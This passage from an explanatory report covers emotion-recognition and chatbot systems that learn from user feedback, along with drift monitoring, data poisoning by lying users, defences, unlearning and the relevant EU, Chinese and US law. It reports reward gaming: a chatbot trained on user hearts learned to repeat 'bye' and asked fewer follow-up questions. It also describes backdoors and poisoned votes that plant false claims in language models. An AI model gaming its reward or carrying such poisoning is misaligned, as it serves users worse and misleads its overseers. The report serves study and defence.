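Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested the idea on real users of Meta's chatbot, who could put a heart on a message. Only about one message in a thousand got a heart, but the chatbot had enough users for the team to collect 100,000 examples. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. Then they compared three versions in public use, each on at least a million prompts.

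| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot learned to say goodbye because people often left a heart at the end of a conversation. The version with the highest weight sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to someone who was still typing. For every 100,000 replies, it received 28 more hearts and said goodbye in about 2,080 more of them.

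The more cheerful tone probably explains more of the gain than the goodbyes do. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, but even if the word itself caused that, the extra goodbyes would have raised the number of hearts by only about 2%. The largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, so using this kind of training on a support line could make calls friendlier but solve fewer problems.

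Han and colleagues favoured the lower weight, which kept some of the gain without the repeated goodbyes. This is evidence that combining rewards can limit the damage, but OpenAI had combined rewards too. The reward model may be safer for testing chatbots than for training them. Across ten versions of the chatbot that the team hadn't trained on hearts, the reward model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. A phone company could likewise compare the anger scores of two versions of its agent without training either version to lower them.

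Other designs change how the reward works. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot that earned a point for empathy only when its reply beat a fixed, middling reference answer. Once a reply beats that answer, more flattery earns nothing, though flattery might still help a reply beat it.

*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) compares several possible replies at the same point in a conversation, scoring each by the user's next emotion (+1, 0 or −1). Because the replies share a starting point, the agent gets no credit for a caller who would have been cheerful anyway, or for one who faked rage at the start of the call. The method needs a simulated user, since a real caller hears only one reply.

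*Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) describes a chatbot reward that adds up emotion scores over several later turns. That would penalise a reply that pleased someone briefly and upset them two turns later, but a caller may not discover a false promise about a bill for a month. The phone company could wait and check whether the caller had to ring again about the same charge. Nobody can fake that result with a tone of voice, although the agent might still learn to discourage people from calling back, much as the booking model learned to talk people out of their trips.

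## Detecting drift and undoing it

Suppose the anger detector has been learning from callers for six months, and the share of calls it flags as angry has fallen from 12% to 8%. Callers may have become calmer, or they may now show anger in ways the detector misses. The detector may also have changed, either because people lied to it or for some innocent reason. The company needs to know which of these happened before it decides what to undo.

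### What a company can detect without labels

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) distinguishes virtual drift from real drift. Virtual drift is a change in the inputs, such as new phone software that makes every voice quieter. Real drift is a change in the right label for a given input. For example, after a price rise, customers might sound as polite as before even though more of them are angry.

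The company can detect virtual drift without labels by comparing new recordings with old ones. It can't detect real drift this way unless the inputs change too. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that any statistic calculated from the inputs alone stays the same as long as the inputs do. In its tests, pure real drift left every label-free measure unchanged.

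Labels solve this problem only if they arrive in time. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated mental-health classifier that became less precise while tests on its most important inputs found no significant change. A monitor with immediate access to the correct labels raised an alarm soon after the decline began. When the labels came a month late, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended. That was almost inevitable because the simulation covered little more than a month, but a support line that waits for quarterly labelling would have the same difficulty.

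A change in the model is easier to isolate. The company can run the same stored recordings through the old and new parameters, and any difference in the scores must come from the model. The company can do this without labels, although it would need them to tell which version was right.

### Comparing new calls with old ones

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way to check whether a measurement such as loudness has changed. The company takes a reference sample of $n$ old calls and a sample of $m$ new ones. For each loudness $x$, it works out the share of calls in each sample that are no louder than $x$. The test uses the largest gap between the two shares:

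$$D = \max_x \big|F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)\big|, \qquad \text{alarm if } D > 1.36\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

If nothing has changed, $D$ exceeds this limit about 5% of the time. With 400 calls in each sample, the limit is 0.096. In the earlier loudness example, phone software that lowered the loudness of every call by 0.05 would produce a gap of about 0.18, so the test would probably detect the change. A company that ran the test every day would get a false alarm about every 20 days.

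The choice of sample affects whether a drift test detects an attack. Fifty shouted calls are only about 2% of a day's 2,200, so they could hardly affect a test on the whole day. But they would make up half of the latest hundred calls, where they would produce a gap of nearly 0.5.

Real detectors use many features at once. The closest experiments on speech concern deepfakes rather than emotion. In *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection*, Wang, Ge and Yamagishi (2025) detected drift caused by new speech generators by measuring the distance between the distributions of new and reference recordings. Further training on similar recordings reduced both the drift and the detector's errors. In *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026) measured how far each recording was from typical genuine and fake speech,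 so that people could review unfamiliar ones. Genuine recordings also drifted from the reference and raised alarms, so an anger detector's monitor might likewise flag an honest caller with an unusual voice.

The company should keep the reference sample fixed. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes monitors that compare each new example with everything they have received so far. After a change, the new examples gradually become part of the reference sample and start to look normal. An attacker who changes the data slowly could benefit from this.

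A moving reference can also cause false alarms. *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (2025) reports a test of a drift detector on written dialogues. The detector flagged 93% of the dialogues with drift and 35% of those without it when the reference was a fixed set of normal messages. When the reference was a window of messages from the same dialogue, it flagged 99% of the dialogues without drift.

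### Adding up small changes

A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, can catch a decline that is too small to stand out on any one day. Suppose staff label 100 random calls a day, and the detector normally gets 20 of them wrong. Each day the company adds the number of errors $e_t$ to a running total, then subtracts the usual 20 and an allowance of 2 for ordinary variation. The total never falls below zero:

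$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - 20 - 2)$$

The company investigates when the total reaches 16, then resets it to zero. Here is how five bad days might add up:

| Day | Errors in 100 calls | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 3 |
| 3 | 27 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 10 |
| 5 | 29 | 17 (alarm) |

The daily number of errors has a standard deviation of 4, so a rule that flagged only days three standard deviations above normal would need 32 errors and miss all of these days. With the settings above, the cumulative test gives roughly one false alarm a year and takes about five days to detect a lasting rise to 26 errors. Raising the alarm level to 20 would cut false alarms to about one every two and a half years but delay detection by about a day. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which applies the same test to groups of AI agents, adjusts the alarm level automatically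 to keep false alarms at a chosen rate.

ADWIN, a common alternative, compares older and newer data within a window whose length it adjusts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* notes that window methods tend to be weaker at detecting small, gradual changes, for which CUSUM is well suited. The company could use CUSUM to detect a steady trickle of lies and a short window to detect bursts of them.

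CUSUM also works on a model's outputs, without labels. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes using it to detect when software that reads chest X-rays starts reporting a finding more or less often than expected. The company could use it to track the share of calls that the anger detector flags as angry. When the fifty liars moved the boundary from 0.50 to 0.63, overall accuracy barely changed, but the share of calls flagged would have fallen from 11.8% to 7.7%. This is the fall described at the start of this section, and it would look the same if callers had become calmer.

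An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation before anyone changes the model, as *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends for hospitals. A company that buys its detector can also monitor it without access to the model itself. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) describes a CUSUM test that needs only the model's predicted probabilities and the true outcomes. On a support line, the true outcomes would be the harder of the two to get.

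### Testing each version on a reference set

Suppose the company tests every version on a reference set of 400 trusted recordings, and the detector gets 80% of them right. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.02$$

or 2 percentage points. A later result of 78% could easily be chance, but 74% is three standard errors below the original, which would happen by chance only about once in 700 tests. To halve the standard error, the company would need 1,600 recordings.

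This calculation assumes that each test uses a fresh sample of recordings. If the company tests both versions on the same recordings, it can use the more sensitive comparison described earlier for reviewed updates, which counts only the recordings that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the new version gets 30 recordings wrong that the old one got right, and 6 right that the old one got wrong, accuracy still falls by 6 points. But the standard error is now 1.5 points, so the fall is four standard errors.

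Serious harm to a small group can still go unnoticed. Suppose 20 of the 400 recordings come from callers with a regional accent, and accuracy on them falls from 80% to 40%. That adds eight errors, which lowers overall accuracy by 2 points, or one standard error. The company would notice a drop this large if it tested the group separately, but with only 20 recordings the group's standard error is 9 points. To detect smaller drops, it would need more recordings from small groups than their share of calls.

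A reference set can also miss a backdoor if none of its recordings contain the trigger. The attack Huang and colleagues tested lowered accuracy on normal speech by an average of 2.36 points, little more than one standard error here. *LLM Hypnosis* reports a similar pattern in a language model trained on users' votes. In one experiment, the share of answers that matched the attacker's false claims rose from 34% to 80.7%, while the score on a general knowledge test rose by 2%.

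The set also becomes outdated. A detector that is never updated will always get the same score on the same recordings, even if its callers have changed completely. A detector that has adapted well to new phone software may do worse on old recordings, so the test could lead the company to reject a useful update. The company could add newly labelled calls every quarter and report results for the old and new parts separately. This extra work is one reason monitoring is expensive. Ferdinan and Kocoń include regular comparison with a clean baseline among defences they describe as costly, unreliable or not always applicable.

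### Before the detector learns from a call

Monitoring finds damage after it has happened. The company can also reduce the damage at each stage between a call and the release of a new version, starting with consent and provenance. Besides the training records that reviewed updates need, it should record which account each call came from and who labelled it. These records let the company keep out files of unknown origin and remove data later. Asking for consent doesn't stop a liar who agrees, and the company loses data from people who refuse. The records are also a privacy risk because they link emotional recordings to named customers.

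Next comes a limit on each user's influence. Suppose one person makes all fifty of the shouted calls in the loudness example and marks each one neutral. If the company lets each account supply only five updates, the neutral average moves to

$$0.7 - 0.4 \times 0.98^{5} \approx 0.34$$

The boundary then moves to about 0.52 instead of 0.63, and the detector misses about 4% of angry calls instead of 23%. But an attacker with ten accounts can still supply fifty updates and cause the larger shift. The limit also reduces what the detector learns from honest people who phone often, such as someone who handles calls for a small business.

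*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves a bound on how much false preferences can influence one method of adjusting language models. The number of preferences that an attacker must control in each round grows with the square root of the number of users. With a hundred times as many users, an attack would be harder because it would need ten times as many false preferences, but the guarantee would cover only a tenth of the previous percentage of hostile users.

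Robust averaging limits the effect of extreme data. Suppose 100 people mark their calls neutral, but ten of them are lying and screamed at a loudness of 1.0. The average loudness is 0.37, but the median, the middle value, is about 0.31. A detector with many parameters could take the median of the changes that different users' data would make to each parameter. This method works only while liars supply less than half of the data. It would also ignore ten honest callers with very loud voices, just as it ignores the liars.

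Companies may not use robust averaging even where they need it. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) reports that plain averaging was the only rule in practical use for federated learning, despite its weakness to oversized changes. Robust rules can also fail. In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) designed attacks to get past several newer rules that limit or filter suspicious changes, and found that all of them were vulnerable.

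The company can also wait before it trains on new labels. If it held them for a week, staff could notice a burst, such as fifty corrections in an hour, and shuffling the week's labels before training would weaken any burst they missed. But the detector would be at least a week behind any change in callers' voices, and waiting does not protect against deliberately false labels that arrive at a steady rate.

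### Keeping the detector close to its original version

A penalty for moving away from the original model limits the harm from labels that get through. In the loudness example, the company could make each update pull the neutral average back toward its original value of 0.3 as strongly as the new call pulls it away:

$$m_{\text{new}} = m + 0.02\,(x-m) + 0.02\,(0.3-m)$$

With the penalty, fifty shouts at 0.7 raise the average to 0.47 instead of 0.55. The boundary is then 0.59, and the detector misses 13% of angry calls. Even if the shouting never stopped, the average couldn't pass 0.5, halfway between 0.3 and 0.7. But the penalty also keeps the detector from fully adjusting to real changes. If neutral callers became louder and averaged 0.4, the detector's average would settle at 0.35.

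Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, studied how strong such a defence should be. They assumed an attacker who sees the model's parameters after every update and uses them to choose the next false example. They calculated an upper limit on the harm any such attacker could do, then set the defence's strength by balancing that limit against the model's ordinary error. Their two examples are a simple classifier and a model that estimates an average with the same kind of update as the loudness detector. They haven't extended the method to anything as complex as a speech encoder.

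Freezing most of the network is a stricter version of the penalty. Methods without gradient updates did slightly better at adapting speech emotion models to new speakers, and Dong and colleagues suggest this is partly because the frozen part keeps what it learned in training. The frozen part also keeps any mistakes from that training.

### Releasing a new version and taking it back

Before release, the company can run the new version beside the old one without acting on its scores. If the fifty liars had moved the new version's boundary to 0.63, the two versions would disagree on about 90 of the day's 2,200 calls. Raters who listened to those calls would find that about 46 of the callers were angry and 44 were not. The new version would be wrong about as often as the old one, but it would miss more angry callers and raise fewer false alarms. This change is much easier to see in the 90 disagreements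 than in an accuracy score. The trial takes extra computing and raters' time, and it can't show how callers will behave once the new scores affect how staff treat them.

Staged release then limits how many people an undetected fault can harm. If the new version handled a random 5% of calls, it would receive about 11 angry callers a day and miss two or three of them. At full release it would miss about 51 a day. Over three days of partial release, it would miss seven or eight of about 33 angry callers, whereas the old version would miss about one. The company could notice this difference if it labelled those calls. Callers would be treated unequally during this time. This stage would probably not reveal a backdoor, because the attacker can wait for full release before using the trigger.

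If something still goes wrong, the company can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. This is quick if the company has kept the old parameters, but it discards everything useful the detector has learned since. After a slow attack, the last undamaged version might be months old. The company must also stop training on the suspect data, or the same fault will return at the next update.

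Rollback may not be worth the trouble after a burst, because correct labels from staff restore the loudness detector in just over an hour.

### Removing one user's influence

Rollback removes everyone's contributions, while unlearning aims to remove only one person's. The company might use unlearning for a liar or for an honest caller who withdraws consent.

For the loudness average, the calculation is simple. Suppose a false label on a call of loudness $x$ arrived when the average was $m$, and $k$ other updates have followed. To remove its effect completely, the company subtracts

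$$0.02 \times 0.98^{k}\,(x-m)$$

from the current average. After 100 further updates, only 13% of the original effect is left to remove.

This doesn't work exactly for a neural network, because each update depends on the model's current predictions. A false label changes those predictions, which changes what the model learns from every later example. The only simple way to be sure of removing the label's influence is to retrain without it, starting from a version that never learned from that user.

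The company could do this with less computation by dividing callers into ten groups, training a separate detector on each group and averaging their scores. To remove one caller, it would retrain only one detector, on a tenth of the data. But training on so little data would make each detector less accurate, especially for rare languages and unusual voices. The company would also need to know which labels the caller supplied, which is hard if a liar used several accounts.

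Adding honest data may not be a substitute for removing poisoned data. *LLM Hypnosis* tested poisoned votes alongside different amounts of ordinary feedback and suggests that the ordinary feedback does little to cancel them. It attributes this to the poisoned examples all pushing toward one answer, while the other feedback mostly concerns different things. Similarly, an anger detector with a backdoor might not learn to ignore the trigger from a million honest calls that don't contain it.

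### What happens over many rounds

Ju and colleagues left repeated rounds of learning unstudied, and the most relevant later work uses images. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied models that learn from one batch of data after another while an attacker poisons some of the batches. At each round $t$, the model balances its loss on the new batch, $L_t$, against a penalty for moving away from its previous parameters:

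$$w_t = \arg\min_w \Big\{ L_t(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|w - w_{t-1}\|_{H_t}^2 \Big\}$$

The matrix $H_t$ sets how strongly the penalty resists change in each direction. Hu and Duan asked when such a defence could guarantee that the error caused by the attacks would shrink toward zero over successive rounds. That depends on how often the attacker strikes, how large each attack is, and whether the false data push in a consistent direction or only add noise.

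| Poisoned batches | Size of each attack | Effect on the data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Consistent push | None |
| A constant share | Unlimited | Consistent push or noise | None |
| A fixed number | Unlimited | Consistent push or noise | Yes, if the system checks for attacks |
| A constant share | Limited | Noise only | Yes |

A support line where some callers falsely press "I was not angry" every week belongs in the top row. The penalty can't solve this because the model can't distinguish steady false reports from a real change in callers. Even without a guarantee, the harm can be small. In the loudness example, a steady rate of one false label in ten moved the boundary only to about 0.52.

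To handle occasional attacks, Hu and Duan compared the model's last two updates after removing the influence of earlier rounds. If the result was much larger than its recent average, they discarded both updates and restored the model from before them, because they couldn't tell which of the two batches was poisoned. With $K$ poisoned batches out of $T$, the remaining error is at most proportional to $K^2/T$. With twice as many poisoned batches, it would take four times as many rounds to reach the same limit.

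They tested this on two image collections, each divided into 100 batches, and poisoned ten batches at random. The method detected every attack. On the collection where they trained only the last layer of an existing network, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. Accuracy there looked "deceptively stable" even without the defence, so a company that watched only accuracy might have missed the attacks. The network they trained from scratch on the other collection was less stable, which supports freezing most of a detector's layers.

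Ten separate attacks can lead the method to discard twenty rounds of learning, half of which contained no lies. If nearly every round contained lies, it would discard nearly everything. Mixing stored clean examples with new ones also helped against occasional attacks, but did much worse than using a penalty when attacks were frequent.

No published experiment appears to combine an emotion model that keeps learning, hostile users and many rounds of updates. The nearest ones each lack at least one of these. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024), for example, simulates people who click on irrelevant results to mistrain a search engine. *Robust Federated Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2022) is closer in subject, but "adversarial attacks" usually means recordings altered to fool a trained model, not false labels.

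| Study | Data | Hostile users | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferdinan and Kocoń | Emotion in text | Simulated liars | One training run |
| Huang and colleagues | Emotion in speech | Poisoned training files | One training run |
| Dong and colleagues | Emotion in speech | None | Repeated, without labels |
| Ju and colleagues | Safety of chat messages | Simulated liars | One training run |
| Hu and Duan | Images | Attacker who knows the model | 100 rounds |
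| Bose and colleagues | Averages and simple classifiers | Attacker who adapts | After every example |

Researchers could fill this gap by feeding a large existing collection of emotional speech recordings to a detector in weekly batches, simulating lies from 1%, 5% or 10% of the speakers, and testing every version on honest speakers, including small groups. They would also need an identical run without liars. Some of the methods that Dong and colleagues tested made speech emotion models less accurate with no attacker present, so a detector that got worse over fifty rounds might have done so without liars.

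## What the law requires of emotion systems that keep learning

If the phone company operated in the European Union, its anger detector would fall under the AI Act, a 2024 law that places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include emotion-recognition systems, but the EU has postponed those duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons. The dates below come from the amended articles, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and from Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026).

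| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Wider permission to use sensitive data to correct bias | 27 July 2026 |
| Duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is in use | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for emotion recognition, including those on continued learning | 2 December 2027 |

So in December 2026 the company has to tell callers about the detector, but it doesn't yet have to show that the detector can withstand poisoning.

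### Which systems the AI Act covers

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data about physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face or voice. Software that reads only the words of a typed complaint is outside this definition, as the law firm CMS notes in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. But the law firm Freshfields says typing style counts as biometric data, so a chat tool that also measured how hard or fast customers typed could be covered.

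Software that only reports a raised voice isn't an emotion recognition system, but it becomes one if it infers anger from that voice. Even the detector in the loudness example would therefore be covered. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, calling anger an "angry attitude" doesn't avoid the rules, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

This boundary has little to do with accuracy. None of the table's rules specific to emotion recognition would apply to a text model like SpanEmo, which often mistook African American dialect for anger.

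The EU AI Act bans inferring emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads these exceptions narrowly, so general monitoring of employees' stress doesn't qualify. Detecting pain or fatigue is allowed because the Act doesn't treat them as emotions.

A call centre may track its customers' anger but not its employees'. Because both voices are on the same recording, the company would have to separate them and score only the caller. It can use the software to train staff if the results don't reach the human resources department, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* that fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

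The duty to inform callers may affect the data, because callers who know that software is checking their voices for anger may exaggerate, as visitors did in the museum experiment.

### Feedback loops and poisoning

Article 15 of the Act has two rules that apply directly to learning from users. The first requires developers of a high-risk system that keeps learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. This rule covers harm that arises without an attacker, such as the bias that results when only callers flagged as angry send corrections.

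The other rule, on security, requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and other attacks. The Act does not specify what share of false labels a system must withstand. It also describes attackers as "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, which does not clearly fit a customer who deliberately submits false labels using a button the company provided. A cautious company would treat those labels as poisoning anyway.

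A system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital products, can also count as meeting the AI Act's security requirements. That wouldn't cover the AI Act's requirements on feedback loops, which fall under robustness in Article 15.

### Planned changes and new assessments

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

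Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels research centre CERRE, interprets this as allowing online learning from users, as long as the system stays within the limits set in its risk assessment.

The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification when that paper appeared in June 2026. The table applies the rules to the anger detector, drawing on CERRE's similar examples from recruitment software. The answers are judgements about how regulators would likely treat it, since none has ruled on such a case.

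| Change to the detector | Could the company plan for it? |
|---|---|
| Quarterly retraining on the same kind of calls | Probably, with limits on errors for each group of callers |
| Online learning from corrections | Possibly, if it can show that the detector stays within tested limits |
| Small private weights for each caller | Probably, if it tests how far they can move a score |
| A lower score for transferring calls | Yes, within a tested range, but even this can change the risks |
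| A new speech encoder | Only if the original plan covered such a replacement, otherwise it may need a new assessment |
| Video of callers' faces | Probably not, because it adds a new kind of data and new risks |
| Scores used to decide who gets a refund | Probably not, because the purpose has changed |

The limits need to cover the detector's results as well as its training procedure. Suppose the plan allowed the detector to miss up to 5% of angry calls. In the loudness example, a steady rate of one false label in ten would keep misses within that limit, but fifty false labels in a row would push them far above it. The definition of a substantial modification doesn't depend on who caused the change, so hostile callers could arguably change the detector beyond what its assessment covered, though the company could restore an earlier version.

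A planned update can also affect other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where an approved update to one system changes the risk scores that others use, so those systems may perform worse even though nobody has altered them. If the phone company trained an automated agent on the detector's scores, it would have to retest the agent after updating the detector.

The provider must also monitor the system after sale, following a plan in its technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, three months before the high-risk rules apply. A company that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties, including this monitoring.

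### What data protection allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what the company can learn from callers. Each use of personal data needs a legal basis, and scoring a call is a different use from training on it. The basis can be the callers' consent, or the company's legitimate interests if the callers' interests and rights don't outweigh them.

Budapest Bank relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis for using software much like the anger detector. The software analysed recorded customer-service calls, estimated speakers' emotions and helped the bank choose whom to ring back. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined the bank 250 million forints, then roughly €650,000, for failing to weigh its customers' interests properly or tell them about the emotion analysis. The case concerned scoring calls, so a company that also trained its software on them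 would have more to justify.

The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data, which includes health data and biometric data used to identify a person uniquely, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain. Voice data scored only for anger is therefore not necessarily sensitive data under the GDPR, even though it is biometric data under the AI Act. If a per-user system identified callers by voice, perhaps to tell apart a couple who share a phone, the company would usually need the callers' explicit consent.

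Testing whether the detector works for callers with dysarthria also involves sensitive data, because the company has to know who has the condition. The amended AI Act lets the company use such data when this is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias and other data would not be adequate. The company must not share the data with other parties, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first. The deletion rule suits a fixed model better than one that keeps learning, which could become biased again after the company had deleted the recordings it needed for the test.

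Callers can often have their recordings and labels deleted. Private weights linked to a caller's account are easy to delete, but removing a caller's data from a shared model is harder. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that whether a trained model still contains personal data depends on the circumstances, including how likely it is that someone could extract the data. If a company trained a model on data unlawfully, a regulator may order it to erase the data or even the model.

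Withdrawing consent has a weaker effect, because it doesn't make earlier training unlawful. A caller who withdraws in June can keep a recording out of July's training, but can't necessarily make the company retrain the version it released in May.

Callers also have a right to make the company correct inaccurate data about them. A filter might exclude a caller's "I was not angry" from training, but the caller could still ask the company to correct the "angry" label in their file.

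### China's rules on human-like AI

China has rules specifically for AI services that imitate human interaction. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required providers to recognise users' emotional states and their dependence on the service, and to intervene when emotions became extreme. It would also have barred providers from training on users' conversations or sensitive personal information without separate consent.

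Five agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The final text replaced the draft, so the draft's terms on emotions and training are evidence of what the regulator wanted, not of current duties. Article 16 of the final measures sets cybersecurity duties, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*.

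Providers must also submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. These rules more obviously apply to an avatar like Emma, offered to the public in mainland China, than to a detector that monitors support calls.

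The draft's two duties would be in tension. A provider would need to read emotions accurately, but could improve its system only with conversations from users who had agreed to training, and those users might not be typical. Hostile users would also pose a greater risk. If enough people faked despair as a joke and the system learned to discount it, the service might fail to intervene for someone in real danger.

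### Deletion orders in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has made companies delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, whose photo-storage app used face recognition. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about this feature and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

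The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a similar order in 2023, after it used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters and wrongly flagged customers. It had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

The closest case involving voice recordings had a milder result. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges that it had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failed to honour parents' deletion requests. The order required Amazon to delete some recordings and barred it from improving its products with voice data that people had asked it to delete. The order didn't require Amazon to destroy Alexa's existing models.

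These cases show that a company that pools everyone's data could lose the whole shared model over one misleading consent form, though none of them involved emotion recognition or users who lied. Records of which calls trained each version of the model would help the company argue for a narrower order.

### Whether the rules favour fixed models

The AI Act permits supervised adaptation. Article 43 specifically mentions systems that keep learning, which would be pointless if every update required a new assessment. The approach resembles the FDA's plans for medical devices. Even when a new assessment is necessary, EU product guidance doesn't require the company to repeat tests on parts the change didn't affect.

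However, planning for more kinds of change means more testing before the first release. CERRE calls the breadth of the original assessment a strategic choice for providers. It recommends that regulators publish examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes this paper. Companies like these would benefit from predictable rules on updates, though CERRE states that the three bear no responsibility for the paper's content.

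Cost alone is a weak reason for a large company to keep its detector fixed. Mills reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, which is about three to five cents a call over the phone company's 800,000 calls a year. The same cost would be a much heavier burden for a small developer, and the estimate may not cover repeated assessments. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the postponement bought time without fixing the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems.

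Emotion recognition also faces a stricter procedure than most other uses on the high-risk list. Providers can assess their own systems only if they follow recognised standards, which are behind schedule. Otherwise an outside body must do the assessment. The amended Act has one code for bodies qualified to assess emotion recognition and another for those qualified to assess systems that learn from their environment, so a company that needed a new assessment might have to wait for a suitable assessor.

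The Act's treatment of older systems creates the strongest incentive to keep a model fixed. A private company's detector that is on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly after that date. The Act's introduction treats a significant change as much the same as a substantial modification. But the exception for planned learning depends on an initial assessment, which an older detector may never have had, so it is unclear whether the exception would cover one. The phone company could avoid this uncertainty by launching its detector in November 2027 and never updating it. If it corrected the detector's errors on unusual voices, the high-risk rules might apply, even though they are meant to prevent such errors.
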